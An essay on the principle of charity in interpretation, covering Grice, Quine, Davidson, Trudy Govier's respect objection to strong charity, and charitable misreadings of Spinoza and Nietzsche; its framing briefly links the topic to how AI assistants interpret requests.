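# The respect objection to charitable interpretation, from arguments to requests made of AI assistants

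## What charitable interpretation is and why it is recommended

Charitable interpretation follows the principle of charity, the rule that when someone's words allow several readings, an interpreter should prefer one on which the speaker is sensible or right. Philosophers of language have used the principle to explain how people understand one another at all, and teachers of critical thinking recommend it for assessing arguments. The respect objection is a complaint about what charity can do to the speaker. It matters in conversation, in scholarship, and for AI assistants, which must settle on a reading of a user's request before they act on it.

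Suppose a woman clearing the breakfast table tells her brother, "Put the milk back in the oven." What was said is the content her words carry in their context, that the milk should go in the oven. What was meant is the content she intended to convey, surely that the milk should go in the fridge. The two differ because of a slip of the tongue. Now suppose her brother notices that the milk is a day past its date, thinks any sensible person would want to get rid of it, and pours it down the sink. He has acted on an improved version of her request, which is content that is better, by the interpreter's standards, than what was said, whether or not the speaker meant it.

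The fridge is also an improvement on the oven, so a single reading can be both what was meant and an improvement on what was said. The sink is only an improvement. The two may feel much alike to the brother, since either way he replaces his sister's words with something more sensible, but only the fridge is supported by evidence about what she meant. She said "back", the household keeps its milk in the fridge, and people easily mix up the names of kitchen appliances.

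Even without a slip, what a speaker means can differ from what they say. In *Logic and Conversation*, the philosopher Paul Grice (1975) imagined someone asking how a friend is getting on in a new job at a bank and hearing that he likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. The person answering may well have meant that the friend is the sort of person to give in to temptation, but did not say so. Hearers also need context to work out what was said. To know what someone has said with "He is in the grip of a vice", a hearer must know who "he" is and whether the vice is a bad habit or a tool.

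On Grice's account, hearers work out what a speaker means by the words used by relying on the Cooperative Principle, the expectation that people in a conversation will contribute whatever its accepted purpose requires at that point. The principle covers more specific maxims, such as to give enough information, to say only what one believes and has evidence for, to be relevant and to be clear. When a remark seems to break a maxim, the hearer looks for a further meaning that would make it cooperative. This helps the hearer find out what the speaker meant, but it doesn't justify replacing that meaning with a better thought, because a remark can be entirely cooperative and still strike the hearer as foolish.

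### Charity as a condition of understanding

Two different principles are called charity, and the shared name caused some confusion in the early 1980s. The logician Ralph Johnson, in *Charity Begins at Home*, traced the term to a 1973 textbook by Stephen Thomas. Nicholas Griffin, in a note printed after the philosopher Trudy Govier's *Uncharitable Thoughts About Charity*, pointed out that Neil Wilson had used it in 1959 for a rule about translation. Johnson accepted the date but replied that Wilson's rule had a different use, and that Thomas's was still the earliest mention he knew of charity as a principle for analysing arguments.

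Wilson wanted to know how a name comes to refer to one individual and not another. In his example, which Siantonas (2023) reconstructs in a doctoral thesis on interpretation, a man named Charles makes five statements about "Caesar". He says that Caesar conquered Gaul, crossed the Rubicon, was murdered on the Ides of March, was addicted to the ablative absolute (a construction in Latin grammar) and was married to Boudica. An investigator who understands every other word searches all the individuals in the universe for the one who fits. Nobody fits all five statements, but Julius Caesar fits the first four and Boudica's husband fits the fifth. Wilson's rule is to choose the individual who makes the largest number of Charles's statements true, so "Caesar" refers to Julius Caesar and Charles is wrong about the marriage.

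Wilson did not argue for the rule directly. Siantonas suggests on his behalf that if a word gets its meaning from its use, and no individual matches Charles's use exactly, the best available match is the natural choice. The rule is narrow, since it covers only names and assumes the rest of the speaker's vocabulary is already understood. It can also give the wrong interpretation. Richard Grandy described a guest, Paul, who arrives at a party, looks at a man drinking a martini and says, "The man with a martini is a philosopher." That man is not a philosopher, but there is a philosopher drinking a martini in the garden, out of sight. An interpreter trying to make Paul's statement true would take him to mean the man in the garden, whom Paul knows nothing about. Paul is plainly talking about the man in front of him, and is mistaken.

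W.V.O. Quine gave charity a larger role in *Word and Object* (1960). He imagined a linguist who must translate the language of a remote people without a dictionary, an interpreter or a related language. If the linguist's translations have these people regularly asserting obvious contradictions, either the whole community reasons absurdly or the translations are bad. Quine favoured the second explanation, because an interlocutor's "silliness, beyond a certain point, is less likely than bad translation". This is an argument from probability, and Siantonas compares it to David Hume's argument that false testimony is always more likely than a miracle. It serves as a check on translations that the linguist has reached by other means, and it counts only against attributing startling errors. Quine applied the same reasoning to speakers of our own language. When a neighbour uses "cool" or "square"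 in a way that sounds absurd, we assume that the neighbour means something different by the word.

Donald Davidson made the strongest claim of the three. His interpreter, too, starts with no knowledge of the speaker's language, and can observe only which sentences the speaker holds true and in what circumstances. But whether someone holds a sentence true depends on what the sentence means and what the person believes, and the interpreter knows neither. Davidson's solution was to assume that the speaker is mostly right. If Kurt says "Es regnet" when it is raining and at no other time, the interpreter may conclude that the sentence is true if and only if it is raining. That conclusion requires assuming that Kurt can generally tell when it is raining. Without some such assumption, the observations would fit any number of combinations of odd meanings and odd beliefs.

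Davidson held that charity "is not an option, but a condition of having a workable theory" (quoted in Govier, *A New Approach to Charity*). He accepted that people make mistakes, but held that mistakes make sense only against a background of true belief. Suppose someone says, wrongly, that there is milk in the fridge. We can identify this as an error about milk and a fridge only because we assume the speaker knows a good deal about both, for instance that fridges are cold and that milk keeps better in them.

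Philosophers dispute how far this reasoning goes. Davidson was willing to doubt that anyone had ever really believed the earth was flat, because a person so wrong about the earth might not be thinking about the earth at all. Siantonas replies that Aristotle argued against named predecessors who did believe it, and that the belief was not unreasonable before there was good evidence against it. Paul Thagard and Richard Nisbett distinguished five strengths of charity, from not assuming in advance that people are irrational to never interpreting them as irrational. They rejected the two strongest because an interpreter can have good evidence that people reason badly. Henry Jackman, however, argues that most critics of Davidson's principle have misdescribed it. Even if Davidson was right that we must count most of a person's beliefs as true, that does not settle whether the sentence they have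 just uttered is true.

### Charity towards arguments

The principle taught in critical thinking courses applies to a reader who already knows the language. Its best-known statement is in Michael Scriven's textbook *Reasoning* (1976), where he tells readers to make the best possible interpretation of the material rather than the worst. Scriven wrote that even where strict grammar would allow an easy refutation, it may be more charitable to reinterpret the passage slightly, so that it means "something that a sensible person would be more likely to have really meant". He did not intend this to excuse every mistake, and said that most people quite often mean things that turn out to be untrue.

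Johnson illustrated the advice with a newspaper editorial against a plan to license cats. The writer declared that cats are free spirits and that "You can no more license cats than you can license the wind." Johnson gave the passage to students who were learning to spot faulty analogies, and many of them found one. Some objected that the wind is not a thing and that nobody can own it. The charitable reading, almost certainly the one the writer intended, is that the line is a joke and the real argument is that cat owners have never had to buy licences and will not start now.

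Readers also use charitable interpretation to supply premises that an arguer has left out. To the argument "She's a redhead, so she's probably quick tempered", Scriven added the premise that most redheaded women are quick tempered. The word "probably" shows that the speaker doesn't need a claim about all redheaded women, which would be much harder to defend. Other textbooks went further. Robert Baum's *Logic* (1975) recommended adding whatever premises would make the argument as good as possible, which may take the reader well beyond what the arguer had in mind.

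In Scriven's wording, "really meant" refers to the speaker's intention, but "sensible person" introduces a standard that the actual speaker may not have met. Govier, who later sorted kinds of charity by their strength, noted in *Uncharitable Thoughts About Charity* that advice to give the "best possible interpretation" may mean only that one should interpret as well as one can, or it may mean that one should get the best possible argument out of the text. Few people would object to careful reading, and Govier suspected that people had accepted the more ambitious policy because they confused the two.

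Charity towards arguments is optional, whereas Davidson's is supposed to be necessary for understanding a speaker at all. The student who accuses the editorial of a faulty analogy knows what "cat", "wind" and "license" mean, and can understand the writer even while judging him unfairly. Without charity, Davidson's interpreter would have no reading of the speaker. Quine's comparison of neighbours with remote peoples might seem to remove this difference, since on his view we are translating all the time. Govier answers in *A New Approach to Charity* that differences of degree can add up to a real difference. A newspaper reader shares most of the writer's language and customs, and has at most a few doubtful phrases to settle. If charity towards arguments is a choice, it needs its own reasons, and writers on the subject usually give three.

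### Fairness, prudence and truth

Scriven puts fairness first, introducing the principle of charity as part of the ethics of argument analysis. He says critics may be harsh, but they should not take advantage of "a mere slip of the tongue" or make too much of a badly worded side point. Johnson adds that people owe one another fair dealing in logic as much as in commerce. It is hard to disagree about the slip, where fairness requires the critic to respond to what the speaker meant. It takes a further argument to show that fairness also requires the critic to repair a mistake the speaker did mean. Johnson himself distinguished giving writers the benefit of the doubt from whitewashing their bad reasoning.

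The prudential reason for charity is that a refutation of a weak version of an argument seldom lasts. The argument's author, or anyone else who likes the conclusion, can reformulate it slightly to escape the objection. This is a sound reason when the critic faces a capable opponent, but it has less force when the author is absent and the critic only wants to win over an audience. Govier points out in *A New Approach to Charity* that prudence alone might then favour an unsympathetic reading and a quick dismissal.

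In *Why Be Charitable?*, Jonathan Adler thought that both reasons made too much of argument as a contest between people. He proposed that if the point of studying arguments is to find out what is true, charity should serve that end. He borrowed the idea of a severe test, one that a false hypothesis would be likely to fail, from Karl Popper's philosophy of science. An objection that defeats a weak statement of an argument may show only that the statement was weak. If the objection defeats the argument at its strongest, there is much better reason to think that the whole line of reasoning fails. Adler allowed that everyday life leaves less room for this, and that people may then reasonably try to take arguments in their authors' own terms. In a note printed after Adler's article, Johnson reported even older advice from a 1969 textbook by Robert Ennis, that readers filling a gap in someone's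 explanation should be "fairly generous to the explainer, but not overgenerous".

The search for truth is the clearest reason to improve on what a speaker said, and the reason that has least to do with the speaker. A rebuilt argument tests a conclusion equally well whether or not anyone meant it. In *Critical thinking, charity and care*, Jacqueline Davies (1999) remarks that the word "charity" leads students to expect a lesson in kindness, although much of the usual case for the principle is self-interested, because readers gain true beliefs and better defences against false ones. Davies also reports Richard Feldman's advice for cases where charity conflicts with faithfulness to the text. Readers should stay close to the text if they want to know whether the author established the conclusion, but may stray further if they want to know whether the conclusion is true and whether considerations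 like the author's support it.

The respect objection is that a charitable reader can replace what a person said with what the reader would rather have heard, which is condescending as well as inaccurate.

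## Govier's objection to making an argument as good as possible

Trudy Govier developed this objection in three texts. She wrote *Uncharitable Thoughts About Charity* in 1981 as a reply to Johnson, and answered Adler in a second short piece in 1982. Her 1987 book, *Problems in Argument Analysis and Evaluation*, includes a chapter on charity called *A New Approach to Charity*. The book was reissued in 2018 with most of the text unchanged and a new introduction to each chapter. In all three texts, Govier argues against the policy of getting the best possible argument out of whatever a person has said. She explicitly calls that policy condescending only in the 1982 reply, and most of her case would stand even if no speaker minded a charitable reading.

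### Three meanings of "best interpretation"

Between careful reading and getting the best possible argument out of a text, Govier placed a third meaning of "best possible interpretation" in 1981. She named all three the following year, in *On Adler On Charity*:

- Truistic charity means interpreting the passage well, with attention to context, irony, ambiguity and shades of meaning.
- Strong charity means interpreting the passage so as to get the best argument out of it that one can.
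- Modest charity applies only where the words actually used license several distinct readings equally. The reader then works with the reading that gives the best argument. In 1987 Govier renamed this moderate charity.

Nobody objects to truistic charity, and a reader needs nothing more to see that the line about licensing the wind is a joke. But careful reading and strong charity can require opposite things, and Govier took an example from Johnson. In January 1981 US senators questioned William French Smith, Ronald Reagan's nominee for Attorney General, about his membership of two private clubs that discriminated against women, black people and other minorities. Smith answered that the country had not reached the point where membership in an all-men's or all-women's club, the Scouts, a women's college or the Davis Cup tennis team should count as evidence of discrimination.

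Johnson thought the comparisons were clearly bad, because nobody belongs to a tennis team in the way people belong to a club, and any separation of players in tennis is for the good of the sport. A strongly charitable reader would therefore cut the comparisons and keep only the claim about clubs. Johnson found that the edited statement had far less force and that the argument had almost disappeared. Govier argued that Smith had made the comparisons in strong terms and obviously meant them to support his conclusion, so a careful reader has to keep them.

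Johnson's remedy was to reserve charity for fully expressed arguments made by serious arguers on serious matters. That would spare critics much work on careless letters to the editor, but it doesn't obviously help with Smith, who seems to meet all three conditions as a nominee for Attorney General answering senators about discrimination. Govier instead proposed dropping strong charity altogether.

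### The case against strong charity

Govier holds that we study other people's arguments to find out whether the reasons they offer are good. A reader who finds a flaw learns that the arguer has not given her good reasons for the conclusion, though she may still accept it on other grounds. If she repairs the flaw before assessing the argument, she never learns this. In Smith's case, the repair would also whitewash bad reasoning by a man who was about to become the country's chief law officer.

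Her next premise is that strong charity lets readers discount evidence of what a person said. Here the 1987 chapter draws on Thagard and Nisbett (1983), in *Rationality and Charity*, who were writing about translation, psychology and economics. By "irrational" they meant falling short of the best available standards of reasoning, and they ranked five rules by strictness:

1. Do not start from the assumption that people are irrational.
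2. Do not favour in advance an interpretation on which they are irrational.
3. Do not judge them irrational without an account, supported by evidence, of what they are doing when they depart from the standards.
4. Judge them irrational only on overwhelming evidence.
5. Never interpret people as irrational.

One of Thagard and Nisbett's examples against rules 4 and 5 was a sentence from Hegel's *Logic*. Hegel wrote that a thing moves because at the same moment it is here and not here. A translator who refused to find contradictions in a great philosopher would have to look for an unusual sense of "and" or "not". But Hegel used the ordinary German words in familiar ways, and the context shows that he was deliberately challenging the principle of contradiction, because he thought Zeno's paradoxes had shown motion to be contradictory. Thagard and Nisbett wrote that to translate him as contradicting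 himself is "merely to take him seriously as a complex and iconoclastic thinker".

Govier classed rule 3 as moderate charity and rules 4 and 5 as strong. She reported that Thagard and Nisbett recommended the first three, but they called rules 1 and 2 too weak to be helpful. They endorsed only rule 3, which requires the interpreter to explain the mistake as well as find it. Their rules also correspond only loosely to charity towards arguments. They limit when an interpreter may find someone irrational, whereas strong charity towards an argument requires the best version available. A sensible speaker can give a weaker argument than that, so an interpreter who applies strong charity can misreport people who have made no mistake.

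Govier also argues that strong charity confuses interpretation with reconstruction. The writings of Heraclitus, a Greek philosopher who lived before Socrates, survive only in fragments. A modern reader can add enough premises to the fragments to produce arguments that would interest philosophers today. Govier holds that this reader is building Heraclitean arguments from some of the original materials and themes, rather than analysing the arguments of Heraclitus. This is acceptable if the reader says what he is doing. This premise therefore counts against attributing the improved version to its supposed author, but not against writing improved versions under one's own name.

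Govier adds in the 1987 chapter that strong charity would make correction impossible, because readers committed to finding every argument sensible would never find one that needs improving. She cites Stephen Stich's reply to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we explain a system's behaviour by crediting it with the beliefs it ought to have. Stich answered that we would then have no coherent way to describe our failures of reasoning, or how we learn to overcome them.

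This goes too far as a criticism of strong charity in general. Rule 5 does rule out correction, but Rule 4 only makes it rare, because the best argument that anyone can get out of a passage may still be a bad one. Govier herself reports, in her 2018 introduction, Adler's later view that even a fairly strong principle of charity would not eliminate fallacies.

Govier's last premise, and the one she returned to most often, is that readers can only judge what is true, plausible or well reasoned by their own standards. Making an argument as good as possible therefore means bringing it as close as possible to what the reader already believes. In *A New Approach to Charity*, Govier warns that with too much charity we seek other people and "find only ourselves". We lose what she calls the "otherness" of other minds. We also lose a practical chance to be corrected, because someone whose argument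 we have reshaped to fit our beliefs can't show us that we are wrong.

Suppose there is good evidence that a community holds a ceremony to bring rain and that rain seldom follows. Govier says outsiders' disbelief in the ceremony is not by itself a reason to deny that the community's members believe it works, when language and context suggest they do believe this. We can understand what purpose the belief serves for them without sharing it. By 2018 writers on charity had named the danger of denying that people hold beliefs we think false "the problem of cultural imperialism". Govier notes that defenders of charity acknowledge this danger but maintain that charity need not go so far.

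The argument from otherness applies even when the repair is good. If someone had supplied Smith with an excellent defence of private clubs, the senators would have learned about clubs but not about how Smith thought.

### Adler's severe test and Davidson's necessity

Adler had defended charity as a way to test a line of reasoning severely by stating the argument at its strongest. Govier replied that Adler writes of "the argument" as if the reader already had one and need only choose between a weaker and a stronger statement of it. The reader actually has a piece of discourse, which might express argument A, B or C, depending on what they add, what they delete and how they take the key terms. Govier says she learned this from teaching. At first she thought her students were slow to pick out premises and conclusions, but later she realised how often a short, plain passage could yield several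 quite different arguments.

The reader applies charity when choosing among these arguments. Adler wanted to know whether the conclusion is correct "given the premises". But a reader who has already altered the premises out of charity finds out only whether the conclusion is correct given different premises. Govier described this as charity "working at the wrong stage".

Govier also doubted that the search for truth gives anyone much reason to interpret other people. A reader who wants the truth about nuclear arms should gather everything relevant to the subject. Unless the author is "somebody pretty special", examining one person's argument is a slow and indirect way to find it. She allowed that strong charity is appropriate when a reader cares only whether a certain conclusion is true, and that such a reader may replace the author's reasons with better ones.

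With that concession, much of the dispute is about the purpose of reading. Adler had described understanding an argument in its own terms as a compromise that people make because their time is limited. Govier thought it was usually the main purpose. Her answer shows that the value of severe tests can't justify reporting the strengthened argument as the author's own, but it doesn't undermine Adler's advice for people who are pursuing a question and don't much mind who said what. According to a note to the 1987 chapter, their views had moved closer, since Adler had come to think the choice between close interpretation and generous reconstruction depends on one's purpose. In 2018 Govier wrote that she should have given more attention to the search for truth as a basis for charity, though she still thought it would support only the moderate kind.

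Davidson claims that charity is a condition of understanding anyone, but this doesn't settle the matter in favour of strong charity. Govier grants that understanding may be impossible without some shared beliefs and a shared logic. It doesn't follow that we must agree with a speaker about the point under discussion. Charity is a presumption that other evidence can outweigh.

Govier may have overstated how strict Davidson's principle was. She says that it would rarely permit us to attribute faulty beliefs or reasoning to anyone. Lewiński, in *The Paradox of Charity*, defends Davidson on this point, noting that he left room for "explicable error". But if Lewiński is right, Davidson's principle does not support strong charity towards arguments either, so Govier can accept the correction.

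### Where Govier makes the charge of disrespect

At the end of her 1981 note, Govier wrote that strong charity undercuts the purpose of analysing arguments, wastes effort, whitewashes bad arguments, confuses interpretation with reconstruction and lets readers put too much of themselves into other people's material. These are all faults of method, and she did not say that strong charity wrongs the speaker.

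Govier made this objection in 1982, at the end of a passage about how other people's words give us access to another mind, and sometimes to another culture or time. She wrote that strong charity directs us to mould what others say to fit our own ideas of a good argument, and so licenses us to project our minds into theirs. Like some other forms of charity, she wrote, it "will frequently be manipulative and condescending".

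Govier gives no separate argument for calling strong charity "manipulative" or "condescending". "Manipulative" presumably refers to the moulding. "Condescending" seems to rest on the comparison with giving to the poor, where the giver can enjoy being better off. By writing "frequently", she allows for strong charity that is neither, and earlier in the same reply she described a likely case, in which a reader only wants to know whether a conclusion is true and so need not claim anything about its author.

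Govier mostly dropped the moral language in her 1987 chapter. She calls an excessive presumption of rationality "overbearing", but she rests her case on evidence, otherness and the purpose of argument. In *Avoiding Toxic Charity in Argumentation*, Stevens describes the chapter's argument for moderate charity as conceptual, but builds a moral argument from it. In 2018 Govier recalled telling Adler that his position risked treating a person's argument as "merely a kind of launching pad" for the reader's own inquiries. That is close to a complaint about using people, though she didn't develop it as one.

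Adler thought it "somewhat patronizing" for a teacher to justify open discussion by saying that it makes students feel comfortable. He preferred to justify it by the chance that one of them will come up with the right idea. On that view, treating what people say as possibly true, and testing it, is a way of taking them seriously. Thagard and Nisbett addressed a related motive for charity, the feeling that it is elitist to say that ordinary people reason badly. They replied that equal rights don't depend on equal skill in reasoning, and that the proper response to poor reasoning is education. They also suspected that believing everyone is rational does some harm. If I assume that my opponents reason perfectly, I have to explain our disagreement in some other way, and I may well conclude that they are selfish or wicked.

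### How Govier derives moderate charity from Grice

Govier thought that neither fairness, prudence nor the search for truth could support charity as a general rule. Fairness and prudence sometimes count against charity, and she objected to Adler's appeal to truth on the grounds that charity alters the premises before anyone tests the reasoning. She looked for a basis in the purpose of arguing, using Grice's Cooperative Principle. Grice addressed his principle to speakers, but Govier treated argument as a special kind of conversation and considered it from the listener's side.

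People argue to persuade one another by giving reasons, and to check their own beliefs against the reasons of others. Many arguers have less honest aims, but Govier compares them to counterfeiters, who depend on the existence of real money. A listener who takes part in the practice should therefore presume, unless there is evidence to the contrary, that the speaker is taking part too, and so is offering what he considers good reasons for something he believes. If his words could express either a well-reasoned or a badly reasoned argument, the presumption favours the well-reasoned one.

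The derivation does not establish strong charity because the presumption concerns what the speaker takes to be good reasons, and either he or the listener may be wrong about them. People mostly argue about things they disagree on, and a listener who interpreted every opponent as agreeing with him would leave nothing to argue about. Shields (2025), in *Charity Principles in Philosophical Argumentation*, similarly treats principles of charity as pragmatic rules for interpreting arguments, not only as moral or epistemic ones.

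The presumption depends on the speaker's taking part, so it no longer applies when we have good evidence that he isn't. Govier says that nobody owes even moderate charity to a twenty-second television advertisement, because we know its sponsors don't mean to persuade by giving reasons.

In one example of the principle, a man writes to a newspaper that Calgary is an unfriendly city because the people at the zoo were unfriendly to him. Govier takes this as a hasty argument, though a strongly charitable reader might take it as a mere expression of annoyance. The man wrote "because", and people write to newspapers to convince others of their opinions. He may have thought the inference sound, or he may have been careless. Even Thagard and Nisbett's rule 3 permits this reading, since they report a good deal of evidence that people trust small samples too much. Subjects in one experiment thought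 that an unusual proportion of male births was no more likely in a hospital with 15 births a day than in one with 45.

The second example comes from a 1985 dispute over burying radioactive waste in Manitoba. James Donnelly, the president of Atomic Energy of Canada, said the evidence showed that reactor wastes could be "safely disposed of" in deep vaults. "Safely" might mean with no risk, or with a small and acceptable risk. Govier thinks that if we think Donnelly is arguing sincerely, we should take him to mean the second, because that claim is more likely to be true.

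### William Gold's column read with strong and with moderate charity

Govier's longest example is a column by William Gold in the *Calgary Herald* of 15 May 1984, written after the Soviet Union decided to boycott the Los Angeles Olympics. Gold was certain that the nuclear weapons already in place would not disappear and that the hostility between the two sides would not abate. He wrote that free societies sympathise with people elsewhere who want to be free, and that every totalitarian regime wants to dominate its neighbours. The challenge, he argued, was to pursue this conflict without total war, and "in that quest" even the loss of the Summer Games was not too great a sacrifice.

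A reader applying strong charity can protect Gold from criticism by suggesting that he may only have been giving opinions with some background, since the column contains no "therefore" or "because" and has many paragraph breaks. If the reader does treat it as an argument, they can soften its boldest claims. Moderate charity allows much less of this.

| What Gold wrote | Read with strong charity | Read with moderate charity |
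|---|---|---|
| The weapons "will not disappear" | They will not disappear in the foreseeable future | They will not disappear, and this is certain |
| "Every totalitarian regime" seeks to dominate its neighbours | Most totalitarian regimes do | Every one does |
| "In that quest", the Games are not too high a price | An opinion, with the Cold War as background | A conclusion drawn from the claims about the Cold War |

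On the moderate reading, Gold's two main claims are that the weapons are permanent, because even successful arms talks could achieve only so much, and that the hostility is permanent, because free and totalitarian societies want incompatible things. Together with the need to avoid total war and the claim that the loss can be limited, these are meant to show that the Games are worth giving up. Govier judges the resulting argument seriously flawed. Albania, for example, was totalitarian in the 1980s but did not seek to dominate its neighbours. The argument also doesn't show why a general conflict justifies sacrificing one sporting event. A reader could add the premise that giving up the Games is the only safe way to pursue the conflict, but that premise would be easy to refute.

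Govier rejects the softer version of the claim about weapons because Gold wrote "Two things are certain". That phrase is weaker evidence than she suggests, because it shows how confident he was but not how long a period he had in mind. Someone can be certain that the weapons will not disappear within twenty years. Earlier in the chapter, Govier gives "never", "not in our time" and "not in the next ten or twenty years" as possible readings. If the text supports them about equally, moderate charity should favour one of the shorter periods. Charity cannot soften "every" in the same way, because replacing it with "most" contradicts the text. The argument is therefore still flawed whichever period Gold meant.

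Govier took care not to improve Gold's argument, but her reconstruction also contains a small improvement that she doesn't mention. Gold wrote that the best to be hoped for from arms talks was "a reduction in the pace of growth". In Govier's list of his premises, the most successful talks would only reduce the amount of weaponry. This is easier to defend, because it allows that the stockpiles might shrink.

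Govier also uses the column to show that fairness doesn't always favour charity. Gold was a respected commentator with perhaps 100,000 readers. Some of them might accept the modest claim that the weapons will be around for a while, and then come to believe, without noticing the change, that they will be around for ever. A critic with an audience of her own would have a duty to point out the ambiguity. Govier says that being fair to Gold means doing so tactfully.

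Donnelly's "safely" seems to call for the same treatment, because people in Manitoba might have taken it to promise no risk at all. Govier's reading of him is compatible with this if the critic evaluates his argument on the more plausible meaning and also tells her readers that the word has another.

### When the evidence favours one reading

Govier states moderate charity in two different ways. She first presents it as a tie-breaker. When context, logical pattern, the speaker's professed intention and words such as "because" support several readings equally, we choose the most plausible argument. She then asks what to do in "the typical case", where the support isn't exactly equal, and promises only the beginnings of an answer. Later in the chapter she writes that we should not attribute implausible claims or faulty inferences to people "unless there is good empirical reason to do so".

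Suppose the evidence slightly favours reading a speaker as having said something foolish rather than something sensible. If moderate charity is only a tie-breaker, it doesn't apply, and the reader should go with the evidence. On the later wording, she has to ask whether a slight advantage is a good reason to choose the foolish reading. If it isn't, she should choose the sensible one, even though the evidence is slightly against it.

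Govier's examples don't settle whether she meant charity only to break ties or also to count when the evidence favors one reading. The Calgary letter plainly contains an argument, the evidence about Donnelly's word was tied, and "every" in Gold's column leaves hardly any doubt. Her description of charity as "one interpretive factor among others" suggests that it can carry some weight even without a tie. Lewiński reads her more strictly. On his account, charity is only a "lifebelt" for an analyst who can't decide between equally supported readings, and evidence always takes priority over the presumption that people are reasonable.

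An interpreter can give plausibility some weight without setting evidence aside. Jacquette (1996), writing about arguments with unstated premises, holds that charity is justified only if their authors are more likely to intend good arguments than bad ones. If they are, the sensibleness of a reading is some evidence that the author meant it. Suppose a writer means the sensible thing four times out of five, but someone who meant the foolish thing would be one and a half times as likely to use these words as someone who meant the sensible thing. The odds are then 4 to 1.5 in favour of the sensible reading, a probability of about 73 per cent. If the writer instead means the foolish thing half the time, the probability of the sensible reading is only 40 per cent.

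A reader who reasons in this way is estimating what the writer meant, not doing him a favour, and a different record would lead her to a different answer. This fits Govier's remark that an arguer's known interests and prejudices may affect how we interpret him, but it doesn't support choosing a reading simply because it makes a better argument.

Moderate charity has two difficulties even when the evidence supports both interpretations equally. First, as Govier noticed in 1981, the best argument in one respect may be worse in another. Giving the man in Calgary the unstated premise that people at the zoo are typical of the city turns a hasty inference into a respectable one but adds a doubtful premise, and moderate charity doesn't settle which version is better. Second, the reader still breaks the tie by her own sense of what is plausible, so moderate charity limits how often she substitutes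 her judgment for the speaker's but doesn't prevent it.

A reader also has to notice that two readings are tied. Stevens (2021), in *Charity for Moral Reasons?*, points out that someone can argue in good faith and still take the first reading that comes to mind. She suspects that moderate charity either demands more than the good faith from which Govier derives it, or demands too little to help a speaker who expresses herself badly.

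## How a charitable reading can misrepresent a speaker

A charitable reader misrepresents a speaker when she reports an improved version of the speaker's words as what the speaker said or meant, though the speaker neither said nor meant it, and she chose that version because it was better. An easy case is William Gold's column on the Olympics, where he wrote that every totalitarian regime seeks to dominate its neighbours. A critic who reports him as saying this of most such regimes, because she thinks no sensible person would say it of all, has misrepresented him in his favour.

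Suppose instead that she distorts Gold's position to make it easier to dismiss, reporting that he wants war with all these regimes. That is a straw man. Or suppose the newspaper misprinted "every" as "most" and she trusted it. She has then honestly misunderstood Gold, and will correct herself when she sees his typescript. The charitable critic may be just as honest, but she already has the right word in front of her and discounts it. Finally, she might write that Gold's claim is false and that a claim about most regimes would have served him better. In Govier's terms, she is then reconstructing his argument rather than interpreting it, and because she says so, she does not misrepresent him.

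Nobody can detect these errors from the critic's report alone. Stevens (2021) notes in *Fooling the Victim* that a straw man becomes apparent only when someone compares it with a more accurate account of the victim's argument. The same is true of a flattering report, but people have less reason to make the comparison because the report sounds sensible and may please the speaker.

### Spinoza and Nietzsche made agreeable

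Melamed (2013), in *Charitable Interpretations and the Political Domestication of Spinoza*, argues that historians of philosophy routinely find a statement they can't accept, decide that so great a philosopher could not have meant it, and attribute a different one to him, sometimes its opposite. Edwin Curley and Gregory Walski, for example, defended the view that Spinoza allowed for many possible worlds. They thought it "tremendously implausible" that this is the only one, and held that nobody should attribute such implausible views to great dead philosophers "without pretty strong textual evidence". Spinoza did write in the *Ethics* that God could not have produced things in any other way or order. Curley and Walski had an explanation of such passages, so the dispute is partly about how much evidence an interpreter should demand before attributing a strange view to a philosopher.

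Melamed replies that nobody should attribute any view to anyone without strong textual evidence. Stern points out in *Some Third Thing* (2016), an article on interpreting Nietzsche, that this is too strict. As far as Stern knows, Nietzsche never wrote that London is north of Paris, but we can safely assume he thought so. A weaker version of Melamed's complaint still holds, because Curley and Walski ask for more evidence of a strange view than of a familiar one, and they judge what is strange by present-day intuitions. Melamed says he has no common-sense intuition about how many worlds are possible, and doesn't see why a shopkeeper's intuition should decide a question in metaphysics.

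Jonathan Bennett's work on Spinoza shows how closely a reading can follow the reader's own opinions. In 1984 Bennett denied that Spinoza's "modes" were tropes (particular instances of properties, such as the redness of one apple), on the grounds that tropes "are nonsense". By 2001 he had decided that tropes were "just fine" and that Spinoza's modes were tropes. Melamed asks why a change in Bennett's view of tropes should alter what Spinoza wrote in the seventeenth century. Bennett has a partial defence. If a theory is better than it looked, a careful philosopher is somewhat more likely to have held it, so an interpreter who had ruled it out may reasonably look at the text again.

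That kind of defence doesn't work for an example Stern takes from Brian Leiter. Leiter finds two incompatible theories of the will in Nietzsche's writings and argues that we should read Nietzsche as committed to the one that current science supports. He adds that if research doesn't support this theory, the charitable reading may be the other one. Experiments that nobody had performed in Nietzsche's lifetime can't show what he was committed to. Stern compares this to betting on both horses in a two-horse race and claiming afterwards that all the money was on the winner.

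Melamed's most detailed evidence concerns politics. Several recent writers present Spinoza as a founder of modern liberalism, and Rebecca Goldstein says that he "fundamentally insisted on the separation of church and state". Melamed contrasts this with the *Theological-Political Treatise*, in which Spinoza makes the sovereign the interpreter of religion and religious duty. Nobody may preach in public, choose ministers, settle a church's doctrines or excommunicate anyone without the sovereign's consent. Spinoza answers the objection that Christ's disciples preached as private men by saying that they had received power over unclean spirits, and that others may follow their example if they too can perform miracles. Spinoza thought belief in such spirits was nonsense, so Melamed takes the exception to be sarcastic.

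In his unfinished *Political Treatise*, Spinoza describes a national religion with "large and magnificent" temples, where only patricians or senators may baptise people or consecrate marriages. Followers of other religions may build as many houses of worship as they like, as long as they are small, modest and somewhat dispersed. Some commentators cite this passage as evidence of religious tolerance. Melamed answers that this is tolerance of the medieval kind, under which a government deserves praise for not expelling or killing a minority.

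The passage about temples comes from Spinoza's design for an aristocracy, and it also says that everyone should be free to say what they think, so it isn't a complete statement of his ideals. Goldstein's phrase would be closer to the truth if it meant only that clergy should have no political power of their own, but people normally use it to mean that the state stays out of religion as well, and Spinoza wanted the state to run religion. Melamed has a good case that the liberal portrait is wrong, but less evidence that charity produced it. Curley and Walski state their principle, whereas Melamed has to infer that political historians bend the text because they admire Spinoza and want him to be relevant. Those historians could have reached the same portrait by quoting selectively, or by reading Spinoza's liberal followers back into him.

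Melamed would still allow charity in one situation, when an author explicitly contradicts himself within a single text. Even then, he wants the interpreter to consider first whether the author meant the contradiction, changed his mind while writing, or had not yet decided.

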